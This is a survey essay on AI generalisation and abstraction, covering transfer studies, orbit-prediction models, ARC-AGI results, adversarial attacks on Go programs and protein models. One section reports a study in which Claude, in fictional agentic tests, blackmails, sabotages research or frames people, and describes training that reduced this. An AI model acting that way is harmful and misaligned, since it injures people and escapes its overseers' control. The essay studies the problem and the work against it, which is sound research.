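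Huan and colleagues also calculated a "transferability index", which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, improved much less at mathematics than the other two, yet its index for other reasoning was 741.5, against 79.6 for the copy with reinforcement learning. Its small gain in mathematics made the divisor small, and its planning score rose from a very low start, producing a large percentage gain that dominated the average for other reasoning.

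The advantage of reinforcement learning may come partly from the amount of training material. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model typically sees several of its own attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, but only one correct solution during imitation. In experiments on a smaller Qwen model, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average over twelve other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation of one solution per problem did worse. With about 138,000 solutions, the same number as in reinforcement learning, imitation did about as well, although roughly 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90 percent of the solutions came from a copy of the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10 percent came from a larger model. Imitation therefore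 does not prevent transfer, though the best version still depended on reinforcement learning to produce most of its examples.

Hou and colleagues then used a language model to sort the solutions into 138 methods. Larger collections included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these collections used the rare methods more often and more successfully on problems outside mathematics. This suggests that part of what carries over is a stock of methods. But again, the scores also depend on how the models present their answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, one imitation-trained model scored 1.1 percent. Guessing would give about 10 percent, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the score.

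The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics problems from the first experiment. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. One possible reason is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, while Qwen had not and so had more to gain from learning how to answer.

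Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by a change in which strategies a model prefers. The model improves at other tasks that need the strategies made more common by training on mathematics, and gets worse at tasks that need the strategies made less common. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before reinforcement learning and 2.66 afterwards. On one programming question, some of its original answers compared neighbouring values found by binary search, a method that repeatedly halves the list being searched. After training, all 16 answers did. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of its 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new to the model, but 16 answers are too few to show that it couldn't already use them.

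### Training in six domains

A stricter test of transfer uses subjects that a model has read little about. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a program's output without running it. They then tested each model in all six domains.

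The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless they were trained on those tasks directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because the original models were trained on a great deal of text about the first three domains and much less about the others. Training in other domains could then draw out existing knowledge of mathematics, but the models had little knowledge of the logic puzzles to draw out. Even within mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped less on the harder tests.

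Newer experiments have had similar results. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four domains it trained on, while its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training in the same domain. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. This result is more surprising because the chat requests probably taught little algebra. In the other direction, training with a simple check for right answers produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks.

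Cheng, Hao and colleagues also trained models on all six sets at once. These models did about as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Adding the 15,000 problems from the other domains did little harm but seldom helped much. This is close to what one would expect if a model learned the six skills separately.

Training on harder problems made the smaller model more specialised. It scored 21.7 on a hard mathematics competition after training only on difficult mathematics, compared with 15.8 after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Its score on a set of simple programming tasks was 73.1, compared with 82.3 after training on the mixture.

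These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and each had only brief extra training, so the experiments don't show how much transfer a much stronger system could achieve. They also provide little evidence about the original training on internet text, which gives a language model most of its breadth. Ideas from one domain may have helped the model learn another at that stage, but testing this would require repeating the original training with whole subjects left out.

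### Problems that share a method or a topic

Gick and Holyoak's stories shared a method with the tumour problem but not a subject. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared method helps AI models more than a shared topic. The study used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), and two methods. Double counting means counting the same things in two ways, such as counting the handshakes at a party first by person and then by pair. The other method looks for an invariant, a quantity that stays the same throughout. For example, if every move turns over two coins, an even number of heads stays even.

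To test a model on probability problems that call for an invariant, researchers trained one copy on combinatorics problems that use the same method and another on probability problems that use a second method. Each copy was trained on 450 worked solutions. They ran this comparison for all four combinations of topic and method, so that an unusually good set of training problems could not favour training on the same method or the same topic overall.

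Five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better on test problems after training on problems with the same method than after training on problems on the same topic. This was true in all 20 comparisons, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points. A second experiment, with different topics and methods, found the same in 20 more comparisons, with an average difference of 14.3 points. Training on the same topic even made the Qwen model worse, by 6.3 points on average in the first experiment. The models weren't simply matching words, because the same-topic problems were more like the test problems by two measures of textual similarity.

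This is good evidence that models can learn something abstract from examples and use it on a different topic. But all the problems are mathematical, so the transfer is fairly near. The experiment also makes it easier to recognise which method to use than it was for the students with the fortress story. A copy that has just studied 450 solutions by one method will tend to try that method on the next problem, much as if it had been given a hint. A stronger system that knows thousands of methods would have to recognise which one a problem needs.

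### Transfer between small artificial worlds

Nobody knows exactly what a language model has read, so it is hard to tell what is new to it. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on puzzles similar to sudoku. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each puzzle also has two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. One rule might forbid repeats on a diagonal, and another might require each number in row 6 to be three more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

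Some networks received a symbolic description of the extra rules, others received two solved puzzles that obeyed the rules, and others received no information about the rules. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each kind of network solved completely.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
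| Pairs of rules that never appeared together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had appeared together in other rules | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never appeared together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In the last row of the table, the networks had trained on rules that link two rows but never on one that links two columns. A person who understood the first kind would understand the second at once. The networks with a description did worse than those with no information. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that networks that always had the description came to rely on it, because they never needed to work out the rules from the numbers in the grid. When the researchers hid the description in half of the training puzzles, the score in the last row rose from 34.6 to 58.8.

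These networks could recombine whole rules well, but they had not fully separated the idea of a link from the rows where they had seen it. More varied training helped considerably, and the networks with descriptions overtook those with solved puzzles once about a fifth of the training worlds mixed the two groups of rules. A much stronger system will have seen many more combinations, but it can't have seen them all, since even a thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs.

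Gangloff and Hůla tested only one network design, with just over a million parameters, and no language models. Their results show that a network can learn all the parts of an idea and still fail to combine them, but they don't show that larger systems must fail in the same way. All their worlds share the basic rules for rows and columns, so the experiments test transfer only between closely related domains.

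### Models that predict orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers tides and falling apples. Under this law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

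Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small share of the true forces as examples. If the model had been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor.

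Vafa and colleagues also used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers about the strength of the force. It found a different wrong formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and in three of the formulas the force did not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

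They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept the details needed to predict legal moves and lost others. This fits Nayebi's point that success at a set of goals does not guarantee that a system represents distinctions those goals never test.

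*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit model's failure to the way it received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at first the model treated two neighbouring positions as no more related than two distant ones. Even after training, its internal map of space was too poor to give the distances it needed to work out the force. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

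What the new model learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, the size and shape of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it was the force that could be read almost perfectly (about 0.999). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

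The Keplerian model predicted better. A longer record of positions makes it less sensitive to small errors, so training for accuracy alone would favour the model without Newton's law. The Newtonian model's result is also less impressive than it sounds, because its task nearly required it to calculate the force. Two recent positions show a planet's speed and direction, so the model only had to add the effect of the force to predict the next position. All its planets also orbited the same sun, so it did not need to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

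The orbit experiments show that a model can predict one domain extremely well without the abstraction a scientist would choose, but not that a system could do without that abstraction across many domains. Newton's law is useful because it also applies to tides, cannonballs and spacecraft, and neither group trained a model to predict all of these. A superintelligence would have to predict them all, and would gain much more from a single law than a model trained only on orbits.

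### Learning reasons and learning cases

Principles of conduct are also abstractions, and a model may or may not apply them outside the situations in which it learned them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it works alone and can advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of trials.

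They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaves well, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the AI also discusses the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 percent.

In a very different set of training examples, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, so Claude has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations affected test results as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in separate automated audits, while training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits.

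Other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

The comparison between 15 and 3 percent is the clearest test of teaching reasons against teaching cases, since the situations were alike and the AI behaved well in both sets. But to get the reasons, the researchers had told Claude to be honest, open and respectful of human decisions while it wrote the examples, and those attitudes may also have helped. In the advice conversations, the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final rewrite by Claude to make the answers fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent, barely below the starting rate.

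The model may also have learned a character more than a set of principles. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not named Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to that role. Learning a character can lead to good behaviour in many domains because the model plays the same character in all of them, but that behaviour may not continue when the model plays someone else.

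Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also saw improvements when they used these methods on later and larger models, but they have no systematic evidence about how the effect changes with scale. Their audits cover only failures that someone thought to look for. A much stronger system would have options that its trainers had never considered, and these experiments cannot show whether it would apply the same principles to those options.

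## What the ARC-AGI tests show about abstraction in unfamiliar problems

A language model that solves a problem may only be remembering a similar one. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) are meant to prevent this by using newly invented problems. A solver has to work out the rules of each problem from a few examples or moves, so remembering other problems should help very little. In 2026, AI systems went from failing the newest of these tests almost completely to getting a perfect score.

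### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

In 2019, Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) includes an easy example. The solver sees a few nine-by-nine grids before and after a change. After the change, each red cell has yellow cells at its corners, and each blue cell has orange cells above, below and on either side. The solver must then apply the same change to a new grid.

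Remembering where the yellow cells went in the examples doesn't help if the red cell is now in a different place. The rule is a small abstraction that depends only on the colours and on which cells are neighbours, so it works for all 6,480 ways to place one red and one blue cell on a grid of this size.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles use similar grids, but each requires several steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third test. About 75 percent of the people who try an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle solve it, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

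ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. The player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

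ARC Prize describes all 135 games as solvable by people. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person would probably not finish all 135 games.

The games also had to differ from one another. ARC Prize considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. This standard is fairly loose, since chess and law would easily count as different in the earlier AIXI example, where they shared 200 bits and a joint description was only about 18 percent shorter than two separate ones.

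Novelty also depends on what a system has practised. A model can generate millions of grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Few hidden puzzles will then be very different from the ones it has seen. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of plain numbers and described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC-AGI. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore published only 25 of the games and made the 110 hidden ones harder and deliberately different.

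### Scores in 2026 and the importance of memory

ARC Prize scores a system on each level by taking the number of actions used by a typical person who finished the level, dividing it by the number the system needs, and squaring the result. If the person needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 40 scores about 6 percent. Thinking does not count as an action. The table shows how scores changed during 2026 under two test set-ups.

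| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models ARC Prize tested in March.

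In the Standard set-up, a model can keep only the thoughts it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and described two problems with this set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for only about 40 grids.

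OpenAI then ran the model on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on these games.

The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted settings like these as fair if they are available to all customers, they were not developed for the test, and testers state the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports scores for both the Standard set-up and the Provider Adapter, which keeps a model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

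Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the Standard set-up but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Nayebi's theorem about memory would lead us to expect this, because an agent that forgets which switch it has tried may try it again.

An agent also needs to remember details that do not yet seem important, because while it is still learning the rules, it may form an abstraction that leaves out details it will need later. Fox and colleagues gave AI agents a complete record of every grid and action, which the agents could search by writing code. On the public games, agents with the record scored an average of 18 percentage points higher than the same kind of agent without it. Adding tools for writing notes helped little. In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a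 simulation of the rules, replayed its past actions in it, and corrected a rule when the predicted grids did not match the recorded ones.

### False and accurate models of a game

Before these improvements, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In the most common failure, described in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a model noticed what an action did but did not figure out how the whole game worked. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had noticed the turning by its fourth step and the dipping by its sixth, but never combined them into a plan.

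A model could also win a level with a false theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, so the theory was useless, but the model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Both models often misidentified the new games as familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. This is transfer, but it made them play worse. Gick and Holyoak's students often made the opposite error, failing to notice that the fortress story was relevant to the tumour problem. An agent that transfers ideas between domains also needs a way to tell when an idea does not fit.

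ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 condensed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 hardly condensed them at all. But memory problems may have caused some of these failures, because ARC Prize scored both models with the Standard set-up, which OpenAI blamed for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's similar confusion.

GPT-6 Astra's notes were much more accurate. It recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented while playing. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of moving parts. The notes reduced a grid of 4,096 cells to the few facts that mattered for the next moves.

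On 96 percent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it needed about 52 percent fewer. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after the systems could finish the games.

Random play could not produce this result, because ARC Prize generally rejected levels that it could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels. Systems can calculate between actions without a time limit, but this does not help much until they have learned the rules. Astra must therefore have learned a usable model of nearly every game from a few moves. This is good evidence of abstraction within an unfamiliar domain.

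A high score is much weaker evidence of transfer between domains, because a system that carried nothing from one game to the next could still get a perfect score if it learned each game quickly enough. When Astra could run code, it wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze game, it started with a pathfinding program, then added programs for combat and moving guards. Astra presumably learned to write such programs during training and transferred that knowledge to the games, but the test doesn't measure how much the knowledge contributed.

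Astra was also expensive. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games in this part of the test, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted. Astra used actions very efficiently, and actions are the closest measure of what Chollet means by experience in the game, but it was less efficient by Yudkowsky's broader standard.

### The December 2026 competition

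ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models. EconoTimes reported in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest and the Grand Prize with 91.25 percent on the hidden puzzles. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03 percent. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

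Several of the leading systems wrote and ran programs. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won an interim prize in June with a small open language model that played the games by writing and running programs. Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper on their searchable record. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several agents separately wrote and tested programs that might produce the right change, and another agent reviewed and revised their answers. In the games, each agent made a few moves to test an idea, then saved the rules it had confirmed or rejected in files it could consult later.

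A program that works for every grid in a puzzle is an abstraction that people can read and check, but it is less clear how much the success of these systems depends on such programs. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that the systems also differ in their language models, memory and planning, so their total scores do not show how much an explicit model of the game contributes. Frieder likewise credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

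Earlier systems had some success without learning a game's rules. The winner of a 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3 used a network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those actions as it could. It scored 12.58 percent.

### Whether right answers come from the intended rule

A system can also get the right answer using a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 simple puzzles from the ConceptARC collection, each based on an idea such as "inside and outside". They asked three AI models for the answer and the rule, then compared the models' rules with those people had given.

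OpenAI's o3 solved 76 percent of the puzzles, and people solved 73 percent. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 percent of its correct answers, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

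The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models received the grids as numbers while people saw pictures. People might also have used the numbers if they had seen them. When the models received pictures, o3 gave the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but the right answer for only 29 percent, so a wrong answer can also come from a model that understood the rule.

Beger and colleagues also replaced the numbers in ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". This should make no difference to a solver that has found the intended rule. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Its performance therefore depended partly on the usual format, but it kept most of its score on both tests.

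Another test is whether a model can use the same rule in different ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to do five things with the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle:

- write a program that applies it
- judge whether other examples follow it
- make a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid

The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five of these tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 newly invented puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8 percent.

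Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. If it passed each one 90 percent of the time and its mistakes were random, it would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The researchers also mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, and they did not measure how often people would pass all five. But the models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which is harder to explain if they had fully understood it.

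*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a rule consistently. It used 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten grids to solve. The best model tested, the open Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. An answer with one wrong cell counted as a failure, so some failures may be slips in applying the right rule.

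A much smaller network that trained only on these puzzles solved 18 percent of the grids after three examples per puzzle and 77 percent after 24. Both versions took the same test, but the second needed eight times as much experience, and that kind of difference is part of what Chollet's definition of intelligence measures.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity inside the models even when the puzzles looked different. In Qwen's middle layers, the activity for one puzzle was closer to that for another with the same operation than to that for a puzzle with a different operation about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure barely changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Models therefore seem to form abstractions that apply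 to many puzzles, though the researchers have not shown that the models use them to find the answers.

All these studies used models smaller or older than the current leaders on ARC-AGI-3. The games are also a stricter test of whether a rule is right, because a player with a false theory may win one level and then fail the next, as Opus 4.7 did. Astra could hardly have finished almost every level in so few actions if most of its theories were badly wrong. Some of its theories could still be wrong about situations that no level included, just as the Othello models were wrong about parts of the board.

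### ARC Prize's view of a perfect score

ARC Prize considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much real work is less orderly, and its goals are often unclear.

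The results weaken ARC Prize's claim in March that AI models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of a domain, while human reasoning is not. ARC Prize argued that models do well only where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly during training. Astra succeeded in games whose rules it had to discover. But developers can generate and check similar games, as they can with grid puzzles, so a model might have been trained on many of them. ARC Prize warned about this kind of preparation, and hiding the test games does not fully prevent it.

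ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. A player in ARC-AGI-3 only has to discover rules that a designer wrote, whereas a scientist may need a concept nobody has thought of yet.

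## Superhuman systems that lack some understanding

A system can get a perfect score on a test and still be wrong about situations the test leaves out. Researchers usually find such mistakes only by searching for them, and they have searched especially hard in the board game Go. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years when, in 2022, researchers found that the programs kept losing to a trick that a novice can learn to counter.

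### How Go programs misjudged rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups are safe from capture.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Wang and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo, rather than to play Go well. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own moves.

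The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules that Go programs use. A simple restriction on when KataGo may pass stopped this attack. A new attacker, trained against the corrected program, then found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

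KataGo is much stronger than any person when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. Longer searches helped only a little. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a very good home computer. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

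KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. This is awkward for any definition of superintelligence that compares a system's performance in a domain with the best person's, because such a definition assumes that each has a single level of performance there. KataGo plays far better than people in ordinary games of Go, but worse than an expert who knows the trick. The Go results therefore extend Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that ability across many domains can't be reduced to one number, since the same is true of ability at Go alone.

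### Attempts to repair the programs

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games, again by capturing a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, after more than twice as much of this special training. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. The third used a different type of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small patches and combines the results, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it evaluated the safety of groups by a local method that failed on large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore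 trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

New attackers beat all three. The table gives win rates for attacks on rings only.

| Go program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with special training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more special training | 4,096 | 65% |
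| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates also depend on how long each attacker trained, so they are a poor guide to which program was safest. The defences increased the resources needed for an attack. One attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4 percent when it examined 4,096.

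Any one attack was easy to defend against. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But it failed again when the next attacker made a ring of a slightly different size or shape, or put different stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to a ring of any size or position, just as a child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers of any length. The programs seem to have learned the variations more or less one at a time.

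Tseng and colleagues may slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn. Wang and colleagues had compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, which completed a ring on one of them. The activity differed clearly in a few places deep in the network, so something in it responds to rings. KataGo lacked a way to use that information correctly for rings in general.

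Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play caused the weakness. An opponent with the same blind spot never sets the trap, so the program never loses by falling into it. This explains well how the weakness arose, but less completely why it survived, since 18 percent of the nine-round defender's training games were against an attacker. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still fix the weakness, though finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

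All these programs date from 2022 to 2024 and learned only Go. They show that a system can be extremely good in a domain without an abstraction that beginners acquire, but they leave open whether a system that had also learned about fences, sieges and nooses would have had the same trouble with rings.

### Protein models and the physics of binding

A scientific model can be right for the wrong reasons for years because, unlike a Go program, it has no opponent who profits from its mistakes. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but a psychologist found that he was watching for small movements in the people who asked the questions, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell recommends studying AI with the methods psychologists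 use on babies and animals, whose thinking also has to be inferred from their behavior.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran a test of this kind on models that predict protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. Models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 take the chain's sequence and a small molecule's formula and predict how the two will fit together, which no person can do by eye. *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-folding Learn the Physics of Protein-Ligand Interactions* (2025) tested whether the models rely on the forces that hold the molecule in place.

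Masters and colleagues used an enzyme called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They changed the amino acids that line its pocket in three ways:

- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills much of the pocket.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different shape and chemical character.

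A chemist would expect any of these changes to displace ATP from the pocket, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models mostly still placed it there. In some of the predictions for the blocked pocket, atoms of ATP and the protein overlapped, which is physically impossible.

The test is a little unfair because these models have to put the molecule somewhere and cannot indicate that it would float away. The altered proteins were also unlike anything in nature. But the overlapping atoms are still an error, and the choice of the old pocket suggests that the models had learned where ATP sits in proteins of this family more than why it sits there. Like the model that predicted orbits without Newton's law, they can be accurate on familiar cases but unreliable when someone changes what makes the molecule bind.

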